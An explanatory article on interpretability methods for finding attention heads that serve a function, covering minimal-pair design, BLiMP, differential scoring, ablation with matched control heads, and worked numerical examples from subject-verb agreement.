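# Locating functional attention heads with minimal pairs, interventions and matched controls

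## Attention heads and the five steps of the experiment

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most current models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from some token positions to others. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use to test methods, has 144 heads across twelve layers. Many later models have a thousand or more.

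Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, often want to know which attention heads perform a given function, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Many run much the same experiment. They build pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, score every head by how differently it behaves on the two prompts, rank the heads, intervene on the top ones, and compare the resulting damage with that from the same intervention on control heads. The claim at stake is that the behaviour depends on these heads more than on others, and that these heads matter for this behaviour more than for other behaviours.

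### What a head computes

A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at every token position. The vector starts as a numerical code for the token, and each layer adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Only the heads, therefore, carry information from one position to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the attention layer so that each head appears as a separate unit, which suits experiments on individual heads.

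Let l stand for the layer, h for the head within it, and r(l, j) for the residual stream at position j as layer l receives it. Leaving aside a rescaling step at the entrance to the layer, the head's output at position i is

z(l, h, i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) · V · r(l, j)

The weights a(i, j) make up the attention pattern. The head computes a query vector from position i and a key vector from each position j up to i, and takes the dot product of the query with each key. Softmax then turns these match scores into the weights, which are positive and sum to one. The matrix V extracts a value from each position, which is the content the head copies. So z is a weighted average of these values, a short vector of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers.

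In the usual computer code, a layer joins the z vectors of all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix, the output projection. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one block O(h) for each head, leaves the result as it was:

O · [z(l, 1), z(l, 2), …] = O(1) · z(l, 1) + O(2) · z(l, 2) + …

This identity makes the experiment possible. Each head adds its own term to the residual stream, so a researcher can delete or replace one term without changing the other heads in the layer. But the layers above take the altered stream as input and respond to it nonlinearly, so the change in the model's final output can be larger or smaller than the missing term alone would suggest.

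As Elhage and colleagues point out, the tokens a head reads from are also separable from the information it copies. After "The keys to the cabinet", one head might put most of its attention weight on "keys" and copy the fact that the word is plural. Another could have the same attention pattern but copy the fact that the word denotes a small metal object, so a picture of the pattern would not distinguish the two heads.

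The two prompts of a pair are x⁺ and x⁻, and z(l, h) is a head's output at the relevant position, usually the last. The behavioural measure m(x) is a number for how well the model performs the behaviour under study on prompt x, and m(x, S) is the same measure with the set of heads S disabled.

### Logits and the logit difference

The most common choice for m starts from the logits, the raw scores that the model computes for every token in its vocabulary after the last layer. Softmax turns them into probabilities, and the natural logarithm of a probability is the log-probability:

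ln p(w) = logit(w) − ln Σᵥ exp(logit(v))

The last term is the same for every candidate word w, so subtracting one word's log-probability from another's cancels it. The result is the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", a model assigned "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the logit difference between "she" and "he" was ln(22.4/3.1), or about 2.0. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%, and the difference fell to about −2.6. Changing one word thus moved the logit difference by about 4.6 and raised the odds of "he" against "she" more than ninetyfold.

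If an intervention lowers both logits by the same amount, the logit difference does not change, even though the model may now predict something other than a pronoun. The log-probability of the correct word would reflect that damage, but it would also reflect damage unrelated to the contrast between the two words.

### The five steps on one example

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". Because "cabinet" comes between the subject and the verb, a model cannot get both prompts right by matching the verb to the nearest noun.

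The experimenter begins with a set of minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the property under study. Here x⁺ has a plural subject and x⁻ a singular one. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to find components and a separate 192 to evaluate them. They used only nouns and verbs that form a single token, so the two prompts in each pair line up token by token.

The second step is to compute a differential score for every head. A simple score is the average length of the difference between the vectors z(l, h) on x⁺ and x⁻ at the last position. A head that carries the subject's number should score higher than one that carries only information about "cabinet", which should score close to zero because both prompts contain that word. The third step is to sort the heads by score and fix the selected set S as the top k heads.

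The fourth step is the first to alter the model. The experimenter ablates the heads in S, which means removing their contribution, for instance by replacing their outputs with an average over many prompts. The effect is the average of m(x) − m(x, S) over held-out prompts, which were not used to choose the heads. Yao and colleagues divide this drop by the original value of m, so 0 means no damage and 1 means the preference for the correct verb is gone. In pythia-1b, a small open model, the log-probability gap between the verbs averaged 3.48 at the end of training, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct verb. Ablating a set of heads with a score of 0.5 would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1.

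Finally, the experimenter repeats the ablation on control sets of the same size as S. A layer-matched control is a random set of heads outside S, with the same number from each layer as S. A low-ranked control takes heads from the bottom of the ranking. Many experimenters also test the effect of ablating S on an off-target task, where performance should not change if the heads in S serve only the function under study.

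| Step | What the researcher does | False conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal pairs | Varies one property and holds the rest of the prompt constant | "These heads track agreement", when they respond to length, vocabulary or topic |
| 2. Differential score | Measures how each head's behaviour changes within a pair | "This head serves the function", when it is equally active on every prompt |
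| 3. Ranking and selection | Applies one rule to all heads and fixes the set before the test | "We predicted these heads", when the choice came after seeing what breaks |
| 4. Intervention | Disables the selected heads on held-out prompts | "The heads respond to the property, so the behaviour depends on them" |
| 5. Controls | Disables comparable heads in the same way | "The damage shows that these heads are special", when any k heads would do |

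Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, show how the last two steps can weaken a plausible explanation. Earlier work had found four heads in GPT-2 small that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects, as one would expect of heads that handle this relation. Timkey and Linzen forced these four heads to attend only to the wrong noun in sentences such as "The woman by the window is", then checked whether the model continued with a word that suits a woman ("amused") or a window ("dusty"). On a scale where 1 means the model behaves as though "woman" were the only noun and 0 means it behaves as though "window" were, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The heads have some influence, but the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

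They then applied the same kind of intervention to 500 random sets of four other heads. On the word-pair measure, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of the statistical resamplings, too often to pass their 5% threshold. On a second measure, which uses the whole next-word distribution, the figure was 3.5%, which passes. The results are mixed and might change under stricter controls, since the random sets came from the whole model rather than from the same layers as the four heads.

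How much a head matters depends partly on what other routes the network has for the same information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a pilot on a tiny agreement model with two layers and one head per layer. Blocking the one attention link between subject and verb cut accuracy to about 50% in three training runs. A model like GPT-2 small, by contrast, has many more routes by which the subject's number can reach the verb.

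### Where the parts came from

The fourth step follows the reasoning neurologists have used since Paul Broca in 1861, inferring what a brain region does from what patients lose when a stroke destroys it. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) draws this parallel, explaining that measurements of activity show which regions take part in a task, while lesions show which ones the task requires. Scoring by difference also has a precedent in neuroscience. The functional localiser finds a region by contrasting brain activity in two conditions, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies this method to language models.

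Minimal pairs come from linguistics. In the 1990s and 2000s, psycholinguists used sentences with phrases like "the key to the cabinets" to provoke agreement errors in human speakers. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) traces its test sentences to that work and to grammatical tests for language models from 2018.

The practice of switching heads off and measuring the change in performance grew out of research on head pruning. The two best-known pruning papers appeared in May 2019 and dealt mainly with translation models that are tiny by present standards, so their results are little guide to current systems. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by 1 to keep it or by 0 to switch it off. In an English-French model, they switched off the 96 self-attention heads of the encoder (the part that reads the source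 sentence) one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, as measured by BLEU, a score of overlap with human translations, and four of those eight improved it.

Michel and colleagues found that the models could do without most heads individually, but not without most of them at once. They ranked the heads by a gradient-based estimate of importance and removed the least important first. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and about 40% in a version of the language model BERT that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, before performance dropped sharply.

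In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) came closer to the present question by asking what the important heads do. Heads that ranked high in their analysis tended to have recognisable roles: some attended to the neighbouring word, some to a word in a particular grammatical relation, and one in the first layer to the rarest words in the sentence. They then continued training the model with a penalty on the number of active heads. On English-Russian translation, this removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and lowered BLEU by 0.15. The heads with clear positional or grammatical roles were the last to be removed. Because the encoder kept training as it lost heads, the remaining ones may have taken over work from the others, so the result does not show what the original model would lose if the same 38 were deleted without further training.

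Removing a head with a recognisable role does not always have a measurable effect. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), removing any single head did not significantly change the quality score of the summaries, even when the head had an interpretable attention pattern. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) interprets the pruning results as a sign of redundancy, and *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds something similar in a theoretical model, where about one head per hidden feature is enough. In the five-step experiment, a null result from a single head is therefore weak evidence, because another head may be supplying the same information. This is one reason to ablate a set of heads.

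Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to attention heads. This method measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. For example, if a drug gives patients a headache and they take aspirin for it, the aspirin also affects the outcome. In their experiments, the treatment is a changed word in the prompt and the mediator is an attention head. They left the prompt unchanged but gave a head the attention weights it would have had with "he" in place of "she", so any change in the output had passed through that head. This is an early form of activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a counterfactual run. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144 for a set of sentences about gender stereotypes.

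Induction heads are the best-known example of attention heads with an identified function. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's logit. The sequence is random so that the model can't rely on memorised phrases. The researchers suspected that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as its context grows, and supported this with more than 50,000 head ablations in 34 models over the course of training. They described their evidence as causal for small models but only correlational for large models with MLPs. Later work has tried to separate induction heads from function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly encode the current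 task. For instance, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ablates each kind after excluding the top 2% of the other, and compares the results with ablations of random sets of heads.

### A template without a name

The whole sequence has no standard name, perhaps because its parts come from so many places. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) describe an "idealized template" with four steps: find a candidate location by some heuristic, collect the model's internal activity, edit that activity at the location, and count an expected change in behaviour as support. The template doesn't include control heads, and Wang and Veitch show how leaving them out can mislead. They picked 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B by how well a simple classifier could tell true from false answers from the heads' outputs. Optimising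 an edit at those heads made the model about as truthful as training across all heads could make it, but the same procedure at 16 random heads often worked just as well. The finding does not transfer directly to ablation, which removes something from the model rather than steering it, but it is a strong argument for the fifth step, testing control heads.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, says that a related combination of methods is widely used but has no agreed validation protocol. His own study follows a different order. He first ablates every head and ranks the heads by selectivity, which is the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task. He then examines what information the selected heads carry.

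Other studies combine or skip steps. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, build careful minimal pairs for verb agreement in 29 languages, but score each head directly by patching it and keep the top 20. Yao and colleagues also find their agreement heads by intervening on them. Timkey and Linzen skipped the scoring and took their four heads from the earlier study. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) is closer to the full sequence. It uses minimally different test items and compares the effects of ablating content-sensitive, abstraction-sensitive and random heads. A fresh set of prompts matters even more when the score is itself an intervention, because some heads rank high partly by luck, and measuring their effect again on the same prompts would count that luck as function.

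## Minimal pairs and what they hold constant

A differential score reflects every difference between two prompts, including unintended ones, so its meaning depends on how the researcher built the pairs. A perfect minimal pair, which differs only in the property under study, is impossible because changing the property means changing at least one token, and some head may respond to that token for unrelated reasons. Researchers instead match the prompts on the features most likely to confound the comparison.

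In the agreement example, the critical token is the subject noun because it determines which verb form is correct. Each pair below changes the subject's number, as intended, but also changes something else.

| Feature that should match | Pair that fails to match it | What a high-scoring head may respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "The key to the cabinet" / "The votes in the senate" | Politics as opposed to furniture |
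| Vocabulary | "The key to the cabinet" / "The locks on the cabinet" | The word "locks" or the word "on" |
| Token count | "The key to the cabinet" / "The keys to the old cabinet" | Whatever stands a fixed distance back |
| Position of the critical token | "The key to the cabinet" / "By the cabinet the keys" | Whichever noun comes last |
| Answer format | "True or false: the key is here" / "Yes or no: the keys are here" | The list of permitted answers |

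Difficulty should match too, although it is harder to check by eye.

"The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" match on all five features in the table, as long as the model's tokeniser turns "key" and "keys" into one token each. If the second sentence is instead "The keys to the cabinets", the correct verbs are still "is" and "are" and the sentences look just as natural, but both nouns have changed. A head that copies the number of the nearest noun and ignores the subject scores close to zero on the first pair, where "cabinet" stays singular. On the second pair, its output switches from singular to plural, so it scores as high as a head that tracks the subject.

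Ablation would not expose the mistake if the held-out prompts had the same flaw. When the two nouns always agree in number, the nearest noun reliably predicts the verb, so removing this head may well reduce the logit difference more than removing random heads does. The researcher would then report this head as an agreement head, even though it favours the wrong verb after "The keys to the cabinet".

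### From one pair to a panel

Even the sound pair doesn't hold difficulty constant. In "The key to the cabinet" both nouns are singular, while in "The keys to the cabinet" they differ in number. This conflict makes agreement harder. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) found that GPT-2's accuracy was 22 points lower when a noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb than when none did. A head that responds to the conflict, or just to uncertainty about the next word, would therefore also score high on this pair, and fixing this takes four prompts.

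| | Nearest noun singular | Nearest noun plural |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject singular ("is")** | "The key to the cabinet" | "The key to the cabinets" (conflict) |
| **Subject plural ("are")** | "The keys to the cabinet" (conflict) | "The keys to the cabinets" |

Write z(s, n) for a head's output when the subject has number s and the nearest noun has number n. The effect of the subject's number is then the average of the two differences between the rows:

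Δ = ½ [z(pl, sg) − z(sg, sg)] + ½ [z(pl, pl) − z(sg, pl)]

If a head tracks the subject, both brackets contain the same difference and Δ is large. If a head copies the nearest noun, both brackets are zero. A head whose output shifts by a vector c whenever the nouns conflict adds +c to the first bracket and −c to the second. These shifts cancel only if the researcher averages the vectors before measuring their length. The simple score in the previous section measures each length first, so it would include the full length of c.

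A panel of minimal pairs needs many nouns, because with only one, a head that responds to plurals looks the same as a head that responds to the word "keys". It also needs several sentence templates. In a single template, the subject is always the same distance from the verb, so a head that attends to a fixed position will attend to the subject every time.

The answers need to vary as well. Every pair so far has "is" on one side and "are" on the other, so a head that promotes the word "are" could be mistaken for one that computes agreement. Rotating the verbs ("has" and "have", "was" and "were") helps. In a multiple-choice format, the researcher can go further and counterbalance the options by listing the correct verb as A in half of each condition's prompts and as B in the other half. A preference for one letter then doesn't affect the average difference.

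Some pairs should have the same answer but require different computations to reach it. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key and the cabinet" both call for "are", but the first subject is a plural noun and the second is two singular nouns joined by "and". A head that only promotes "are" should behave the same way on both. A head that distinguishes them is responding either to how the subject becomes plural or to the word "and", so it helps to include more than one construction here too. Transfer tests, which a later section covers, use same-answer controls for a similar purpose.

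### BLiMP, the standard grammatical panel

Most researchers who need a ready-made panel for English grammar use BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Its 67 sets, which Warstadt and colleagues call paradigms, each contain 1,000 pairs and together cover twelve areas of grammar. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

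Linguists wrote the templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The two sentences in each pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. The program sometimes produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are then equally odd. To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had twenty people judge five pairs from each paradigm. The majority judgment agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time, and individual judgments agreed 88.6% of the time. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for low structural diversity and implausible meanings.

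BLiMP often tests one rule with two kinds of minimal pair. One paradigm contrasts "that chair" with "that chairs", changing the noun, and a companion paradigm changes the determiner to produce "those chair". In the paradigms on "that" and question words like "what", the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested mostly succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed (an empty slot where the questioned phrase would otherwise stand), and failed when it contained a gap it should not have. A researcher who tested only the missing-gap pairs would have credited the models with a rule they did not have, and might have searched for the heads that implement it.

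BLiMP was built to grade models, so a researcher who wants to score heads with it has to check first that the tokens in each pair of sentences line up. BLiMP measures length in vocabulary entries, so "visit" and "drop by" both have length one. Such mismatches fall at random on the good and bad sentences and largely cancel in an average accuracy, but within a single pair they shift every later token by one position. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) scores BLiMP sentences by log-probability per token, which adjusts for the number of tokens but doesn't realign their positions.

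The position of the difference within the sentence also matters. "The cat eats mice" and "The cat eat mice" are identical up to the verb. Heads cannot attend to later words, so at "cat", where the model predicts the verb, every head has the same output in both sentences and therefore a differential score of zero. Differences appear only once the model has processed the wrong verb, and a head that scores high there may be responding to the violation. "The cat eats mice" and "The cats eats mice" differ before the verb, so researchers can score the heads at the point where the model predicts it. Warstadt and colleagues found that the two designs gave broadly similar accuracies, but they test different things when used to locate heads.

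Other researchers use BLiMP only to measure the damage from disrupting heads. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, ranked heads by how often a word's strongest attention went to a grammatically related word in ordinary English text. In "He sat on the chair", for example, "sat" is related directly to "chair" and in two steps, through "chair", to "on". The researchers then made the top 10% of heads spread their attention evenly over earlier words, leaving the weight on the first token unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, BLiMP accuracy fell by 1.35 points for the heads chosen by direct relations, 4.81 for those chosen by two-step relations, and 7.11 for both sets together. All three drops were larger than those from random sets of the same number of heads.

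Without minimal pairs, position seriously confounds this kind of ranking. A preposition often comes right after the word it relates to, so a head that always attends to the previous token can seem to track grammar. Sashida and colleagues tested for this by leaving out adjacent words. For the relation between "sat" and "on", the best head's success rate in GPT-2 XL fell from 0.711 to 0.566, still well above the 0.407 for the direct relation. For the relation between a noun and a preposition, as in "head of an investment firm", it fell from 0.764 to 0.373, below the 0.426 for the direct relation between the two nouns. In that case, most of the two-step relation's apparent advantage came from adjacency.

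### Whether to keep pairs the model gets wrong

Many experimenters discard the pairs the model gets wrong, on the grounds that a behaviour must exist before anyone can look for its causes. If the model does not prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", no set of heads is producing that preference, so ablation cannot remove it. The normalised effect that Yao and colleagues used also becomes unstable, because it divides by a logit difference that may be close to zero.

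If a study keeps only the pairs the model gets right, its result applies only to prompts the model already handles. How much this excludes depends on the task. GPT-2 was right on 99.6% of BLiMP's pairs about reflexive pronouns ("Many girls insulted themselves"), so the filter would remove about 0.4% of them. It was right on 70.6% of the pairs about island effects, which limit the parts of a sentence that a speaker can ask about, so the filter would remove 29.4%.

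A correct answer also does not guarantee that the behaviour is present, because chance accuracy on BLiMP is 50%. Suppose, as a rough model, that GPT-2 reliably gets some of the island pairs right and picks at random on the rest. An accuracy of 70.6% would then mean that it reliably gets 41.2% of the pairs right and another 29.4% right by chance, so about four in ten of the pairs that passed the filter would have passed by chance.

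Filtering can also undo the counterbalancing. Models make more errors when the nouns conflict, so filtering prompts individually removes more of the conflict prompts and leaves the four cells of the design unequal. Keeping or dropping all four prompts together avoids this but makes the panel smaller. A filtered panel also starts at 100% accuracy, so any change in the answers after an ablation counts as damage, even if the ablated heads are irrelevant. The controls must therefore use the same filtered prompts. It seems best to report the share of pairs kept, and the ablation effect on the full panel as well.

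### A broad contrast and a tight one

Two studies that borrow the functional localiser from neuroscience show how much the results depend on the contrast used. Both score units rather than attention heads, where a unit is a single number in the residual stream at the output of a layer. Disabling one unit removes a small part of what many heads and MLPs have added to the stream. These studies can guide the choice of contrast, but they don't identify any attention heads.

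In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a broad contrast that neuroscientists had developed to find the brain's language areas. It consists of 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve pronounceable non-words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". They compared the size of each unit's activation in the two conditions and selected the units that responded most reliably to sentences. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 units, the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

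Inputs with the same number of words had different numbers of tokens, because tokenisers split words into pieces, so the researchers cut every input to at most twelve tokens. This equalises the length, but an unfamiliar string usually takes more tokens than a common word, so the shortened inputs probably contained fewer non-words than words.

They then ablated the selected units in ten models and compared the damage with that from ablating three random sets of the remaining units. In GPT2-Large, ablating the top 1% reduced BLiMP accuracy from 83.55% to 66.09%, against 82.70% for random units. On SyntaxGym, another test of grammar, accuracy fell from 78.50% to 41.07%, against 76.87% for random units. The random controls make it hard to attribute these large drops to the number of units removed alone.

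It is much less clear what the units do. Sentences differ from strings of non-words in vocabulary, grammar, meaning and predictability, and a unit that responds to any of these can be selected. To try to separate these differences, AlKhamissi and colleagues added two kinds of input: real words in scrambled order, and sentences with non-words in place of the content words ("After the bonter melivered the perlen"). Together with sentences and scrambled non-words, these form a square like the one for "key" and "cabinet", with real words on one axis and grammatical structure on the other. The selected units' response profile resembled that of the brain's language areas, which respond most to full sentences, less when either real words or structure is missing, and least when both are missing. The broad contrast had therefore selected units that respond to a mixture of the two. The ablation was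 equally unspecific. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B without its language units repeated the word "fool", and the researchers acknowledge that a model in this state cannot do any task given in words.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* takes its pairs from BLiMP for a tight contrast. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (ACL 2026) compared each unit's activation at the last token of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, separately for all 67 paradigms, in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used 500 pairs to find the top 1% of units and the other 500 to measure the effect of setting those units to zero.

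Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 points, against 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek-7B to 20.91 in Gemma-3-4B. The gap between selected and random units narrowed under other settings. With 5% of units, the drop was 15.17 points against 12.72 for random units, and when the top 1% were set to an average activation instead of zero, it was 7.88 against 5.82. Intervening on the selected units lowers accuracy more than intervening on random ones, but in these two settings random units produce most of the same drop.

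The study also directly tests whether one template is enough. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split a paradigm in half, the units selected with each half overlapped by 63% to 95%. Across different paradigms for subject-verb agreement, the average overlap was only 40%. High overlap between halves of one template is therefore a poor guide to whether the result will hold for another template, even one that tests the same rule. The number of pairs also matters. In a separate set of 40 agreement pairs, the units selected with each half of 20 overlapped less with each other than the units selected with the whole set overlapped with those from BLiMP.

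As a control, the researchers in the same study took grammatical sentences and swapped a noun or verb for another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. The units selected by this contrast overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, compared with 1% expected by chance. Units for different types of agreement overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%, and with units for other areas of grammar by 6% to 8%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units respond mainly to syntax. But the lowest overlap between types of agreement is barely above the overlap with the swapped-word units. Some agreement units may therefore respond to any unexpected word, so even a one-word contrast does not fully determine what a component responds to.

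GPT2-XL appears in both studies, so their results can be roughly compared. Ablating 1% of its units lowered BLiMP accuracy by 8.5 points with the broad contrast and by about 4.1 with the tight one. The broad contrast captures more of what a language task needs, since any unit that handles words, order or meaning can respond differently to a sentence and a string of non-words, but it doesn't show which of those differences a given unit responds to. The tight contrast has a smaller effect and supports a narrower claim. A further caution for research on heads is that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found most of the agreement units in the MLPs when they searched the outputs of attention layers and MLPs separately. Attention layers supplied more of the units for relations that often span longer distances, such as those between a pronoun and its antecedent.

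A loose contrast can fail to isolate the units it targets. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for mathematics units by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic. They looked for units that handle other people's beliefs by contrasting ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. Across 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, ablating the top 1% of units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than ablating random units. On three tests of reasoning about beliefs, ablating the units from the arithmetic contrast reduced accuracy more than ablating those from the belief contrast.

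The stimuli may explain this. In the version of the arithmetic contrast that AlKhamissi and colleagues describe, a hard problem is "151 + 192" and an easy one is "7 + 15". The hard problem also has more digits and a longer answer. The contrast would therefore also pick out units that process longer or less predictable input, and those units could matter as much for a long story about beliefs as for sums. A tighter pair would be "151 + 192" and "151 + 142", which have the same number of digits in the problem and the answer, but only the first requires carrying.

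The correct answers may also confound the belief contrast. Each prompt includes its answer, and the researchers averaged activations over all the prompt's tokens. In their printed example, the belief story ends in "False" and the photograph story in "True". If the other stories tend to follow this pattern, some of the selected units may only distinguish those two words. Jamaa and colleagues propose adding a second contrast, between 48 stories about pain and 48 versions with the pain removed, and keeping only the units that both contrasts select. This would remove units that respond to a flaw in only one contrast, so it would help to the extent that the two contrasts have different flaws.

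## Scoring each head by its difference between conditions

After assembling a panel of minimal pairs, the researcher scores every head. Scoring a head only by how active it is on the prompts of interest, whether measured by its attention to certain tokens or by the size of its output, doesn't work well because many heads are just as active on all other prompts.

The problem is clearest with attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. If a model receives "The keys to the cabinet" with no special start token in front, the first token is "The". Ranking heads by their attention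 to "The keys" would then mostly find heads that attend to the first token of any text.

Heads that give the most attention to the start token tend to contribute little. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, measured this attention for each head in three models, then ablated the heads one at a time. Removing any one of the highest-scoring heads changed accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, only slightly. Removing many of them together from Gemma-3-4B, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, lowered average accuracy on eight tasks only from 0.648 to 0.641.

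Output size has the same weakness, since a head can write nearly the same large vector on every prompt. Subtracting the head's activity in the paired condition removes this shared part. If a head's activity is b + e on x⁺ and b on x⁻, the difference is e, however large b is.

The subtraction also removes activity that is common to both conditions but necessary for the behaviour. A head that only marks where the subject is would do the same for "key" and "keys", so it would score zero even if agreement failed without it. A differential score finds the heads that carry the varied property, and these may be only some of the heads the behaviour depends on.

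### Four heads and three rankings

Each cell in the invented example below shows, in logits, how strongly a head pushes the model towards "are" and away from "is". The number before the slash is for the plural prompt and the number after it is for the singular prompt.

| Pair | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The key(s) to the cabinet" | 5.1 / 5.0 | 1.4 / 0.5 | 6.4 / 0.4 | 0.30 / 0.10 |
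| "The label(s) on the bottle" | 4.9 / 5.0 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.31 / 0.10 |
| "The door(s) of the house" | 5.2 / 5.1 | 1.6 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.30 / 0.10 |
| "The road(s) to the farm" | 5.0 / 5.1 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.29 / 0.10 |
| **Average activity** | **5.05** | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| **Mean difference** | 0.00 | 1.00 | **1.50** | 0.20 |
| **Standard deviation of the differences** | 0.12 | 0.08 | 3.00 | 0.008 |
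| **Mean ÷ standard deviation** | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.5 | **24.5** |

For pair p, let d(p) be the head's activity on x⁺ minus its activity on x⁻. With n pairs, the two differential scores are

mean difference: d̄ = (1/n) Σ d(p)

standardised difference: d̄ / SD, where SD = √[ Σ (d(p) − d̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Average activity ranks head A first, although A pushes towards "are" just as hard when the subject is singular. The mean difference ranks A last and C first, but C's score comes almost entirely from the first pair, so C may respond to the word "keys" rather than to plural subjects. Dividing by the standard deviation moves C down and puts D first, because D's difference hardly varies from pair to pair. But D's difference is only 0.2 logits, which multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by about 1.22, while B's difference of 1.0 multiplies them by about 2.7.

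Head B is the best candidate for agreement, but neither differential score ranks it first. A researcher could find it by requiring both a minimum mean difference and a consistent sign across pairs. More pairs would also help, since a standard deviation from four numbers is unreliable. Multiplying the standardised difference by √n gives the paired t-statistic, which leaves the order of the heads unchanged when they all have the same n.

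The same arithmetic applies to any measure of activity. Researchers mostly use four kinds of measure, which differ in what they can show about a head.

### Attention to the critical tokens

Let C(x) be the critical tokens in prompt x, and i the position from which the head reads, usually the last. The attention score is

mean over pairs of [ Σ a(i, j) for j in C(x⁺) − Σ a(i, j) for j in C(x⁻) ]

The difference in attention weight between conditions is a correlational score that measures where a head attends, not what it copies from there. It can fail completely for subject-verb agreement. A head that always attends to the subject puts the same weight on "key" as on "keys" and so scores zero, even if it copies the subject's number correctly each time. The score suits contrasts that change which tokens are relevant, such as a passage that answers the question in one prompt but not in the other.

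Attention weight can also overstate how much a head copies. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vector at the sink position is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a head puts all its weight on a token whose value vector is zero and so outputs zero.

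Some studies still rank heads by raw attention rather than by the difference between conditions. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) scores each head by the attention it sends from the last token to text that annotators marked as useful, and keeps the top five heads.

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, compared a raw score of this kind with a contrastive one. They gave a model a question and 50 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and let s(d) be a head's attention from the question to document d. The raw score is s(d⁺), the attention to the right document. The contrastive score is

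exp(s(d⁺)/t) / Σ exp(s(d)/t), summed over all the documents

where t is a constant that controls how sharply the score favours the most-attended document. Suppose that there are just two documents, and head 1 gives 0.30 of its attention to the right one and 0.35 to the wrong one, while head 2 gives them 0.10 and 0.01. The raw score prefers head 1. With t = 0.1, the contrastive scores are 0.38 and 0.71, so head 2 wins. The contrast here is between documents in one prompt rather than between two prompts, but it serves the same purpose of penalising heads that attend to everything.

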